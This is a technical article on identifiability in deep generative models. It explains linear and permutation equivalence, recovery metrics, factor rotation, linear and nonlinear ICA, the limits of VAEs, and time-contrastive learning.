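# Identifiability and indeterminacy in deep generative models: linear equivalence, then permutation equivalence

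## What it means to identify hidden variables

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains observed data in terms of hidden variables. Factor analysis, the classic example, treats each measurement as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise. Deep generative models replace the weighted sum with a neural network and can closely imitate photographs or recordings. But many different sets of hidden variables can produce exactly the same data, and a model that fits perfectly may have learned any of them. Identifiability theory is the study of how much a perfect fit determines about the hidden variables.

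*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy scene with a tree, a robot and a ball in front of a camera. Each image x has thousands of pixel values, but the images differ only in the horizontal positions of the three objects. These positions, z = (z₁, z₂, z₃), are the latent variables, or latents. A function f, the decoder, turns positions into an image, so that x = f(z), possibly with added camera noise. The model also needs a prior, which is a distribution over z before anyone has seen an image. Repeatedly drawing z from the prior and applying f yields a distribution of images. Training adjusts the decoder and the prior until this distribution matches that of the real images, without ever using the true positions.

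### When two parameter settings count as the same

In classical statistics, a model has parameters θ, and each θ gives a distribution P_θ over possible observations. The model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions, so that P_θ = P_θ̂ implies θ = θ̂. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) illustrate this with a coin in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. If θ is the probability of heads, infinitely many tosses would reveal θ, so the model is identifiable. If a computer instead simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. Neither more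 tosses nor a better fitting method can distinguish these two pairs of parameters, because they give the same distribution.

Neural networks fail the classical test because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so the weights are never unique. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the function f itself, rather than the weights, as the parameter, so that θ stands for a decoder together with a prior. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) notes that identifying the decoder does not in general identify its weights.

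Requiring the data to determine even the decoder function f is too strict. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Rotating the latents leaves this prior unchanged, and a new decoder that first undoes the rotation and then applies f produces the same images with the same frequencies. The two models fit equally well but assign different latents to the same image. A transformation like this, which changes the latents but leaves the data distribution unchanged once the decoder compensates, is an indeterminacy of the model. The usual response is to weaken the definition by choosing an equivalence relation ~ and calling the model identifiable up to ~ if P_θ = P_θ̂ implies θ ~ θ̂. A theorem of this form is more informative when ~ treats fewer models as equivalent.

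### The map between two models' latents

To compare two models that fit the same data, take a latent z in the first, decode it into an image, and look up which latent in the second model gives that image:

v(z) = f̂⁻¹(f(z)).

The map v is well defined only if each decoder sends different latents to different images and both decoders cover the same set of images. Noise can be ignored if two models whose noisy outputs have the same distribution also have the same distribution of noiseless outputs, which holds for ordinary Gaussian noise. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the two models then give the same data distribution exactly when v maps the first prior to the second. If f(z) and f̂(ẑ) have the same distribution, applying f̂⁻¹ to both shows that v(z) and ẑ do too. Applying f̂ to v(z) and ẑ proves the converse. To find what the data leave undetermined, we can therefore ask which maps v are possible.

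According to *Identifying Metric Structures*, without further restrictions on the model, the latent variables of a general deep latent-variable model can be identified only up to an arbitrary diffeomorphism of the latent space, meaning a smooth map with a smooth inverse.

*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) contrasts this with a simpler model in which only rotations remain. The general class is so wide because any such map h gives a second model that produces the same images. The second model's prior is the distribution of h(z), and its decoder undoes h before applying f.

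Restricting the decoder and the prior shrinks the set of possible v, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a general theorem on how these restrictions combine. Each of the most important classes is contained in the one above it.

| Class of v | Form | What stays unknown in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | No restriction beyond having an inverse | Almost everything: a learned coordinate may be a tangled function of all three positions |
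| Affine map | v(z) = Az + b, with A invertible | Which directions in latent space belong to which object: a learned coordinate may be a weighted sum of all three positions |
| Block permutation | A reorders groups of coordinates and mixes only within a group | The order of the groups and the axes inside each |
| Scaled permutation | Each learned coordinate is a multiple of one true coordinate, plus a constant | The order of the objects, and the unit, direction and zero point of each position |
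| Identity | v(z) = z | Nothing |

Block permutations matter when an object has several latents. If the scene also recorded each object's vertical position, there would be six latents in three pairs, and a block permutation would keep the robot's latents separate from the ball's while mixing the robot's horizontal and vertical positions. The choices a scaled permutation leaves open are mostly conventions. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, ask whether an object's coordinate should run left to right or right to left, which no data could settle. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use the term strong identifiability only when the identity is the sole transformation left open.

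One common class of transformations is not part of this chain. A componentwise transformation reorders the coordinates and then applies a separate invertible function, possibly curved, to each one. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) list this class alongside the affine maps and the scaled permutations in *Who Guards the Guardians?* Such a transformation never mixes the robot with the ball, but it can stretch the robot's scale unevenly, so that equal steps across the yard become unequal steps in the latent.

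Many identifiability proofs narrow the indeterminacy in two steps. The linear step shows that v must be affine, at least after a fixed function is applied to each coordinate. The permutation step uses a further assumption to show that the matrix can only reorder and rescale. Khemakhem and colleagues prove one theorem for the linear step and two for the permutation step. Lachapelle and colleagues adapt the same linear step but use sparse dependence among the latents for the permutation step. Separating the steps is useful because they require different assumptions, and a model may meet only those for the linear step.

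### Linear and permutation equivalence

In the simplest case, two models are linearly equivalent if their decoders cover the same images and there are an invertible matrix L and a vector b such that, for every image x,

f⁻¹(x) = L f̂⁻¹(x) + b.

In terms of the latents, z = Lẑ + b, and v is the affine map from z back to ẑ. "Linear" is used a little loosely here, since the map includes a shift. The models are permutation-equivalent if L also has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column. With two latents, z₁ = 3ẑ₂ + 1 and z₂ = −2ẑ₁ meet this condition, while z₁ = ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ and z₂ = ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ give only linear equivalence. "Disentanglement" has many vague uses in machine learning, but Lachapelle and colleagues define a learned model as disentangled exactly when it is permutation-equivalent to the model that generated the data.

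These definitions suit Gaussian latents with a variance of one and a changing mean. To cover other priors, the theory turns to exponential families. Let u be an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity on which the prior depends, such as a time segment, a class label or the command sent to the robot. Each latent then has a density of the form

p(z | u) = h(z) exp{T(z)·λ(u) − ψ(u)}.

Here the sufficient statistic T(z) is a list of k functions of the latent z, and the natural parameter λ(u) is a list of k weights that depend on the condition u. The base measure h(z) does not depend on u, and ψ(u) makes the density integrate to one. The proofs can use linear algebra because the latent and the condition interact only through the inner product T(z)·λ(u).

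For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², expanding the square in the exponent gives

−(z − μ)²/(2σ²) = (μ/σ²)z − (1/(2σ²))z² − μ²/(2σ²).

So T(z) = (z, z²), λ = (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)) and k = 2. The last term doesn't contain z, so it goes into ψ. For example, a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 give natural parameters of 0.75 and −0.125. If the variance stays at one, the z² term doesn't depend on u and moves into h, which leaves T(z) = z and λ = μ, as in the simple case. If the mean stays at zero and only the variance changes, T(z) = z².

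The general definitions apply T before comparing. Stack the statistics of all n latents into one vector T(z) with nk entries. Linear equivalence then requires

T(f⁻¹(x)) = L T(f̂⁻¹(x)) + b,

where L is an invertible matrix with nk rows and columns. Khemakhem and colleagues allow the second model a statistic of its own on the right-hand side. Lachapelle and colleagues use the same T for both models but also require the natural parameters to correspond, through λ̂ = Lᵀλ + c. The transpose comes straight from the exponent: putting L T(ẑ) + b in place of T(z) turns T(z)·λ into T(ẑ)·Lᵀλ, plus a term without latents.

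Linearly equivalent latents need not be linear functions of each other, because the definition applies T to the latents before relating them linearly. For example, if the latents are positive and their logarithms are Gaussian with a fixed variance, then T(z) = log z. The definition then allows z₁ = ẑ₁ẑ₂ and z₂ = ẑ₁/ẑ₂, because log z₁ and log z₂ are the sum and difference of log ẑ₁ and log ẑ₂.

Permutation equivalence in the general case requires L to be a block permutation of the statistics. Each latent i has one partner j in the other model and an invertible k × k matrix Lᵢ such that T(zᵢ) = Lᵢ T(ẑⱼ) + bᵢ. A block here holds the k statistics of a single latent, not several latents of one object. For the Gaussian with changing mean and variance, whose statistics are z and z², this allows only a rescaling and a shift if ẑⱼ ranges over an interval. The first row of the equation gives zᵢ = aẑⱼ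 + cẑⱼ² + d, and squaring it produces a term c²ẑⱼ⁴. The second row makes zᵢ² at most quadratic in ẑⱼ, so c must be zero.

### Agreement between models and agreement with the world

The definitions compare θ with θ̂ but don't specify what the two are. They might be two training runs of the same network, or a trained network and the process that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues distinguish these two cases. Statistical identifiability means that any two optimal solutions of the training problem have the same representations up to a specified class of maps. Structural identifiability means that every optimal solution matches the true latents up to such a class. Nelson and colleagues trace the structural notion to a 1950 econometrics paper by Koopmans and Reiersøl.

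If every solution matches the truth up to an invertible linear map, any two solutions also match each other up to such a map, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The converse fails. For example, when analysts fit a straight line to data from a curved relationship, unlimited data determine the slope and intercept under the usual conditions, so they all get the same line even though the true relationship is curved. Concluding that models that agree with each other also match the truth requires assuming that the model can express the true data-generating process. Researchers can test agreement between runs on any dataset, but they can test agreement with the true latents only when those are known, which usually means using synthetic data.

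### Two scores for recovery

Experiments mostly report two numbers. One is R squared, the coefficient of determination of a linear regression that predicts the true latents from the learned ones. It measures the share of the true latents' variance that the regression explains, and a value of 1 means recovery up to an affine map. When T is not z itself, the regression has to use the transformed latents to test linear equivalence as defined above.

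The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, matches coordinates one to one. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits its use in this field to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. One computes the correlation of every true latent with every learned latent, ignores the signs, and picks the pairing with the highest average:

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|.

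Without the search over pairings, a model that recovered two independent latents perfectly but in swapped order would score zero. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) also computes the score between training runs to measure statistical identifiability. With Pearson correlation, a score of 1 means recovery up to permutation and scaling. A nonlinear componentwise transformation lowers the Pearson score, but it doesn't lower the score under rank correlation if it is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

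A rotation by 45 degrees shows how far the two scores can diverge. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent with variance one, and let the learned latents be

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Regression recovers the true latents exactly, since z₁ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)/√2, so R squared is 1. But each learned latent has a correlation of 1/√2 in absolute value with each true latent, so MCC is about 0.71 under either pairing. With four latents, a rotation that spreads each one evenly over all four coordinates lowers MCC to 0.5, while R squared stays at 1.

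A model that completely mixes two variables can therefore still have an MCC of 0.71, and Joshi and colleagues show that correlated latents or small samples can raise the score further without any disentanglement. Comparing MCC with R squared helps to show how far a method got. In simulations with ten latents, Lachapelle and colleagues found that most of the earlier methods they tested had a high R squared and a low MCC, as expected of a model that has reached linear equivalence but not permutation equivalence.

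## Linear models, and why nonlinear ones fail (1994 to 1999)

The distinction between recovering latents up to a linear map and recovering them individually is older than deep learning. It arose in linear models, where the decoder is a matrix F and each observation is a weighted sum of the latents.

Factor analysis assumes that x = Fz + ε, where the latents z are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, and ε is independent Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The observations are then Gaussian too, with covariance

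Cov(x) = F Cov(z) Fᵀ + Σ = FFᵀ + Σ.

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (QQᵀ = I), which rotates or reflects the latent space. Replacing F with FQ gives a second model with covariance FQQᵀFᵀ + Σ = FFᵀ + Σ, the same as the first. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so the two models give the same distribution of data. Statisticians call this ambiguity factor rotation.

Suppose that pupils take an arithmetic test and a reading test, and that, leaving out the noise, their scores relative to the average are

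x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂.

This looks like two separate abilities, with each test relying mostly on one of them. Both scores have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives

x₁ = 2.12ẑ₁ − 0.71ẑ₂ and x₂ = 2.12ẑ₁ + 0.71ẑ₂,

with the same variances and the same covariance. Now a single general ability drives both tests equally, and the second latent only tilts a pupil towards reading. These are quite different theories of the pupils' minds, but if the latents are Gaussian, no number of test scores can decide between them.

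Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n measurements, n latents and no noise, F has n² entries, but a covariance matrix has only n(n + 1)/2 distinct ones. The difference, n(n − 1)/2, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation (one for two latents, 45 for ten). Factor analysis fixes the latents' distribution in advance, which also fixes their scale. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that the scale is also indeterminate in models that leave this distribution open.

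### Whitening leaves only a rotation

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear decoder but drops the Gaussian latents. A typical application is separating the voices of several people talking at once in a room where each microphone records a different mixture of them. The model is x = Fz, with a square invertible matrix F, no noise, and independent latents, which this literature calls sources. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined the task as finding the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components. Multiplying a source by a nonzero constant and dividing its column of F by the same constant leaves x unchanged, so by convention every source has variance one. Centring the data also lets us take every source's mean as zero.

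Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The variables are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because if one is nonzero, the other must be zero.

Removing the correlations is nevertheless a useful start. Write the covariance of the data as EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D holds its eigenvalues. Then compute

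w = Vx, with V = ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ.

The new variables w are uncorrelated and have variance one, which is why this operation is called whitening, by analogy with white noise. Since w = VFz and the sources also have covariance I,

I = Cov(w) = (VF)(VF)ᵀ.

The remaining unknown matrix VF is therefore orthogonal. Whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, so for two sources only one angle is left, apart from a possible reflection.

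In the example of the two tests, V has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Whitening data from the first model with V happens to return the sources exactly. The second model has the same covariance and so the same V, but whitening its data returns the sources rotated by 45 degrees. A user who sees only covariances cannot tell whether the sources have been rotated.

If the sources are uniform rather than Gaussian, a scatter plot of the whitened data shows which model produced them. Two independent uniform sources fill a square. The whitened data fill an upright square under the first model and a square rotated by 45 degrees under the second. Gaussian sources would produce the same round cloud in both cases.

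The later two-step proofs follow the pattern of linear ICA. One step uses an easily computed property of the data to narrow the set of possible maps, and the other needs a further assumption about the sources to identify their axes. Unlike those proofs, linear ICA assumes a linear decoder, so no proof is needed that the map between two models' latents is linear.

### Why non-Gaussian sources fix the rotation

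The second step rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Let u₁, …, u_N be independent random variables, and form two weighted sums of them:

v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_Nu_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_Nu_N.

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ that appears in both sums, with aᵢ and bᵢ both non-zero, is Gaussian or constant.

The simplest case takes the sum and the difference of two variables. For uniform variables the dependence is easy to see: if u₁ + u₂ is close to its maximum, both variables must be close to theirs, and the difference must be close to zero. To see why only Gaussians escape, let ψᵢ(ω) be the logarithm of the characteristic function E[exp(iωuᵢ)]. If the sum and the difference are independent, their joint characteristic function factorises, so

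ψ₁(ω₁ + ω₂) + ψ₂(ω₁ − ω₂) = g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂)

for some functions g₁ and g₂. Differentiating once in ω₁ and once in ω₂ removes the right-hand side and leaves ψ₁″(ω₁ + ω₂) = ψ₂″(ω₁ − ω₂). The two arguments can vary separately, so both second derivatives must be constant. Then ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, as they are for a Gaussian. The general proof, which Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, set out in full, first shows that each such ψᵢ is a polynomial. It then uses the fact that a characteristic function can be the exponential of a polynomial only if the variable is Gaussian or constant.

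Comon's theorem applies this to ICA. Suppose the sources z are independent and non-constant, at most one is Gaussian, and ẑ = Mz for some invertible matrix M. If the components of ẑ are at least pairwise independent, then M only reorders and rescales the sources. With all variances set to one, M is a signed permutation, which can only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

The proof starts from the whitening argument, which shows that M is orthogonal after rescaling. If M is not a signed permutation, some column has at least two non-zero entries, and it cannot be the only such column. If every other column had a single non-zero entry, those entries would occupy n − 1 different rows, and the remaining column, being perpendicular to the others, could be non-zero only in the one row left. So at least two sources each contribute to two or more components of ẑ. Since those components are independent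 of each other, the Darmois-Skitovich theorem implies that both sources are Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption.

By the same argument, a single Gaussian source does not prevent identification, because it has no other Gaussian to mix with. If there are several Gaussian sources, ICA still recovers all the non-Gaussian ones and leaves only the Gaussian ones mixed with each other, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their textbook.

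In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues give another proof, which works with densities and shows what Gaussian sources lack. Let ẑ = Qz with Q orthogonal, and let qᵢ be the logarithm of the density of source i. The matrix of second derivatives of the log density of ẑ is

Q diag(q₁″(z₁), …, qₙ″(zₙ)) Qᵀ.

If the components of ẑ are independent, their log density is a sum of separate terms, so this matrix must be diagonal at every point. At a point where its eigenvalues qᵢ″(zᵢ) all differ, its eigenvectors are unique apart from order and sign, so the columns of Q must lie along the coordinate axes. If all the sources are Gaussian with variance one, qᵢ″ equals −1 everywhere, and the matrix is −QQᵀ = −I, which is diagonal whatever Q is. With a single Gaussian source, one eigenvalue stays at −1, but we can still choose a point where the others differ from it and from each other. This proof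 needs log densities with continuous second derivatives, so it excludes uniform sources, although Comon's theorem covers them.

### Finding the axes from kurtosis

Uniform sources illustrate how an algorithm can find the remaining angle. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. A uniform variable with mean zero and variance one ranges from −√3 to √3 and has E[y⁴] = 9/5, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2.

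Take two such sources and look at the whitened data along a direction at angle t to the first source's axis. The projection is y = z₁ cos t + z₂ sin t, which also has variance one. Expanding the fourth power gives

E[y⁴] = 1.8 cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + 1.8 sin⁴t.

The 3 to be subtracted equals 3(cos²t + sin²t)², or 3 cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + 3 sin⁴t. The middle terms cancel, and the excess kurtosis is

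−1.2(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

The excess kurtosis is −1.2 at 0 degrees. It rises to −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees, then falls back to −1.2 at 90 degrees. An algorithm that turns the direction until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible therefore ends up on a source's axis. A full turn contains four such directions, one for each source and each sign, and nothing in the data favors one over the others. The pattern is consistent with the central limit theorem, since sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

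Kurtosis is one way to detect a non-Gaussian source, but it can miss some. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) treats the general case with cumulants, a series of statistics in which the second is the variance and the fourth, for variables with variance one, is the excess kurtosis. If the sources are independent, their cumulants of a given order above two determine the rotation, up to the signs and ordering of the sources, exactly when at most one of those cumulants is zero. The third cumulant is zero for every symmetric distribution, so it can't be used to find the rotation for the uniform sources.

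Ribot and colleagues also weaken ICA's independence assumption to pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another but may change its spread. Two signals that tend to become loud at the same moments can satisfy this condition without being independent. The mixing matrix is still identifiable for sufficiently general sources, but dropping the condition for even one ordered pair of sources generally makes it impossible to recover the matrix from any single cumulant above the second. "Sufficiently general" now excludes more than Gaussians. Under the weaker assumption, the fourth cumulant determines the axes only if its values for the sources all differ. Two uniform sources both have the value −1.2, so the directions at 45 degrees, which full independence would rule out, satisfy the weaker condition on this cumulant just as the true axes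 do.

### Independent components of a nonlinear mixture

Independence and non-Gaussian sources, which suffice for linear models, do not suffice when the decoder x = f(z) may be any invertible nonlinear function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that in this case a set of independent components always exists, and that there are infinitely many different sets. Their proof builds such components from the data by a method whose two-variable form Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in 1952.

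We illustrate the construction with people's height x₁ and weight x₂, which are clearly dependent. We assume they have a smooth joint density.

1. Replace height with its percentile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). This is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). At every height these percentiles are again uniform, so knowing the height reveals nothing about y₂, and y₁ and y₂ are independent.
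3. For a third measurement, such as arm length, take the percentile among people with the same height and weight, and continue in this way for any further measurements.
4. To give component i some other distribution, with cumulative distribution function Gᵢ, compute ẑᵢ = Gᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ).

Each step can be undone, because the height percentile determines the height, and the height and y₂ together determine the weight. So the inverse of the procedure is a decoder that turns independent latents into exactly the observed distribution of heights and weights.

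Starting with weight instead would give a weight percentile and a percentile of height for a given weight. These are also independent, but they differ from the first pair. One could also start from any invertible transformation of height and weight, linear or nonlinear. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the result as absurd, because independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as an independent component.

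Non-Gaussian sources do not help, because step 4 can reproduce whatever distributions the true sources have. In the earlier example, whitening left two uniform sources rotated by 45 degrees, so that w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Linear ICA would undo the rotation. Darmois's construction instead rescales w₁ nonlinearly to make it uniform, then builds a second uniform component that is independent of it. The resulting model fits the data perfectly and its latents have the right distribution, but the first latent depends equally on both true sources. The true decoder in this example is linear, so the failure comes from allowing the learned decoder to be nonlinear.

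The textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues reports an argument by Lin for why independence of the sources can identify a linear decoder but not a nonlinear one. Near any one point, a smooth decoder can be approximated by a matrix, and the independence of n sources places n(n − 1)/2 constraints on that matrix, too few to determine it. A linear decoder has the same matrix everywhere, so constraints from a second point can supply what is missing. A nonlinear decoder's matrix changes from point to point, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom at each point, as many as a rotation in n dimensions has.

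Restricting the decoder can therefore restore identifiability. For two sources, Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained a solution that is unique up to a rotation by requiring the decoder to be conformal (angle-preserving) and making some further assumptions. Taleb and Jutten studied the case where each sensor applies its own nonlinear function to a linear mixture of the sources. Under weak conditions, the sources are then identifiable up to order, scale and sign, as in linear ICA. Taleb and Jutten's model is reasonable for microphones that distort sound, but a neural network that generates images satisfies neither restriction.

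### Why a standard variational autoencoder inherits the problem

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains a decoder together with an encoder, a second network that estimates the latents behind each observation. It maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The standard VAE has a fixed prior of independent Gaussian latents with variance one, so it has the same rotational indeterminacy as factor analysis.

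A nonlinear decoder leaves more indeterminacy than rotations alone. With two latents, for example, we can turn each point around the origin by |z|² radians, so that a point at distance 1 turns by 57 degrees and a point at distance 2 by 229 degrees. The Gaussian density is constant on every circle around the origin, and turning a circle leaves its points evenly spread, so the prior stays the same. But this transformation mixes the two coordinates in a way that no matrix can undo. A perfect fit with a flexible decoder therefore doesn't guarantee even linear equivalence, let alone permutation equivalence.

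A different fixed prior would not solve the problem. If two latents are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a Gaussian with the inverse Gaussian cumulative distribution function, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5) first becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). The uniform prior is unchanged, but both new coordinates depend on both old ones. The same procedure works for any independent latents with continuous distributions, and Darmois's construction can first make dependent latents independent. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a deep latent-variable model is unidentifiable whenever its prior doesn't depend on an auxiliary variable.

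In the late 2010s, many researchers nevertheless tried to obtain disentangled latents by adding terms to the VAE's training objective. The β-VAE and its successors had adjustable settings meant to encourage separate factors, but no proof that they would recover the true ones. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues tested the main variants in *Challenging common assumptions in the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations*. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets whose true factors were known. The random seed and the strength of the added terms affected the disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. They also proved an impossibility result, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe as a slight variation on Darmois's construction.

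The experiments agree with the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the proofs, because a low score can also come from incomplete training or a flawed metric. An architecture or training procedure may happen to favour the true axes, so the proofs don't imply that every run must fail. But the quality of the fit can't show whether this has happened.

The negative results also assume that the data have no temporal structure. Hyvärinen states this limit on the 1999 result in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers. Darmois's construction makes the components independent under a single joint distribution. If the sources' distributions change from one stretch of a recording to the next while the decoder stays the same, a single map has to make the components independent in every stretch. A map built from the percentiles of one stretch will generally fail to do this in the others.

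## Changing conditions leave only a linear map (2016 to 2020)

Brain recordings, videos and share prices all have calm and volatile stretches. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used such changes to get around the 1999 impossibility result. They assumed that the distributions of the sources change from one time segment to the next, while the decoder f stays the same throughout the recording. They required f to be smooth and invertible but left it otherwise unrestricted.

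In segment u, source i has the log density

log p(zᵢ | u) = λᵢ(u)T(zᵢ) − ψᵢ(u).

This is an exponential family with one statistic per source, T(z), which Hyvärinen and Morioka write as q(s). Setting T(z) = −z²/2 gives a Gaussian whose variance changes between segments. Setting T(z) = −|z| gives a Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

### A classifier that tells time segments apart

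Time-contrastive learning (TCL), the method that Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed, turns the search for sources into a classification problem.

1. Cut the recording into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label each data point with the number of its segment.
3. Train a neural network to predict the label from the data point alone. The last hidden layer outputs n features, φ(x), and a final layer computes a score wᵤ·φ(x) + bᵤ for each segment u.

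The labels are based on when each data point was recorded, so nobody has to annotate the data. After training, the user discards the final layer and keeps the features.

To see why the features contain the sources, consider what an optimal classifier computes. By Bayes' rule, if the segments are equally long, the log odds that x came from segment u rather than segment 1 are log p(x | u) − log p(x | 1). A flexible enough network with unlimited data reaches these odds exactly. With the score of segment 1 fixed at zero, this means that

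wᵤ·φ(x) + bᵤ = log p(x | u) − log p(x | 1).

Writing each density in terms of the sources adds a term for how much the decoder stretches or squeezes space near x, namely the log of the Jacobian determinant of f⁻¹. The decoder is the same in both segments, so this term cancels and leaves

wᵤ·φ(x) + bᵤ = Σᵢ (λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(1))T(zᵢ) − ψ(u) + ψ(1),

where ψ(u) is the sum of the ψᵢ(u). However complicated the decoder is, this equation is linear in the features and in the statistics of the sources.

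For example, two Gaussian sources might have mean zero and variances (1, 1) in the first segment, (4, 1) in the second and (1, 4) in the third. The log odds of the second segment against the first are then (3/8)z₁² − log 2, and those of the third against the first are (3/8)z₂² − log 2. A data point with z₁ = 2 is about 2.2 times as likely in the second segment as in the first. A network can reach the right odds with the features z₁² and z₂², or equally well with z₁² + z₂² and z₁² − z₂², because the final layer can add and subtract them. Training therefore determines the features only up to a linear map.

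The general proof collects the equations for all segments into one linear system. If the vectors λ(u) − λ(1) span all n dimensions, the system has a unique solution for the statistics,

T(z) = Aφ(x) + d,

where T(z) now stands for the vector (T(z₁), …, T(zₙ)). Two Gaussian sources with equal variances in every segment would violate the condition, because no equation would then separate T(z₁) from T(z₂). The matrix A is also invertible. Otherwise some weighted sum of T(z₁), …, T(zₙ) would be constant, which is impossible if each source can vary by itself.

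### Independence within a segment is not enough for ICA

Linear ICA can remove the matrix A if the statistics T(zᵢ) are non-Gaussian and independent. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that these statistics cannot be Gaussian, because T must have an upper limit for the density to integrate to one, and a Gaussian variable has none.

Independence is harder to guarantee because the model makes the sources independent within each segment, but ICA is applied to features from the whole recording. In their preprint of May 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka treated the statistics as independent without further conditions. In the published version, they noted that the sources may be dependent once the segments are pooled, and they added the condition that the parameters λᵢ(u) vary randomly across segments, independently for each source.

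The three segments above satisfy the condition for the linear step, but whenever one source has a high variance, the other has a low one. If the segments are equally long, z₁² and z₂² have a pooled covariance of 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and a correlation of about −0.07. An ICA algorithm that starts by whitening returns uncorrelated components, so it cannot return z₁² and z₂² exactly, however long the segments are. A fourth segment of the same length, with variances (4, 4), would make the pooled sources independent, because each variance of one source would then occur equally often with each variance of the other.

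Real sources can easily violate this condition, for instance when a financial crisis makes many share prices volatile at once. Khemakhem and colleagues also object that the argument for the ICA step needs an unlimited number of segments with random distributions, which is unrealistic when there are only a few segments. The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues accordingly lists independence over the pooled data as an additional assumption, which TCL's linear step doesn't need.

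Even a successful ICA step returns only T(zᵢ), such as a square or an absolute value, not zᵢ itself. If T depends only on |z| and is strictly monotonic in it, the sign can in principle be recovered. The points where zᵢ = 0, at which T(zᵢ) reaches its maximum, divide the space of observations into two halves. Giving T(zᵢ) opposite signs in the two halves yields a strictly monotonic function of zᵢ. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this may be very difficult in practice.

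### Tests on artificial sources and brain recordings

To test both steps, Hyvärinen and Morioka generated 20 Laplacian sources in segments of 512 points. They drew each source's standard deviation in each segment at random between 0 and 1, which suits the ICA step. They mixed the sources with an invertible neural network, trained a feature network with the same number of layers, and ran FastICA, a standard linear ICA algorithm, on the features. They scored the results by the mean correlation between the true and estimated T(zᵢ).

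TCL recovered the statistics reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures. Three other methods failed on them: a linear ICA method that uses changing variances, an older nonlinear method based on kernels, and a denoising autoencoder, which learns features by reconstructing corrupted data. The linear method did very well when the mixture was linear. TCL's recovery score rose with the number of segments and fell with the depth of the mixing network. Its classification accuracy fell as segments were added, because some inevitably had similar distributions. Low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that TCL has failed to recover the sources.

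Hyvärinen and Morioka also applied TCL to magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. The data came from nine volunteers and 306 sensors. They learned the features from resting recordings cut into 12.5-second segments, then used them to classify other recordings by whether the volunteers were receiving sounds, images, touches or no stimulus. TCL's features gave higher accuracy than those of the other methods, and networks with three or four layers did better than a linear one.

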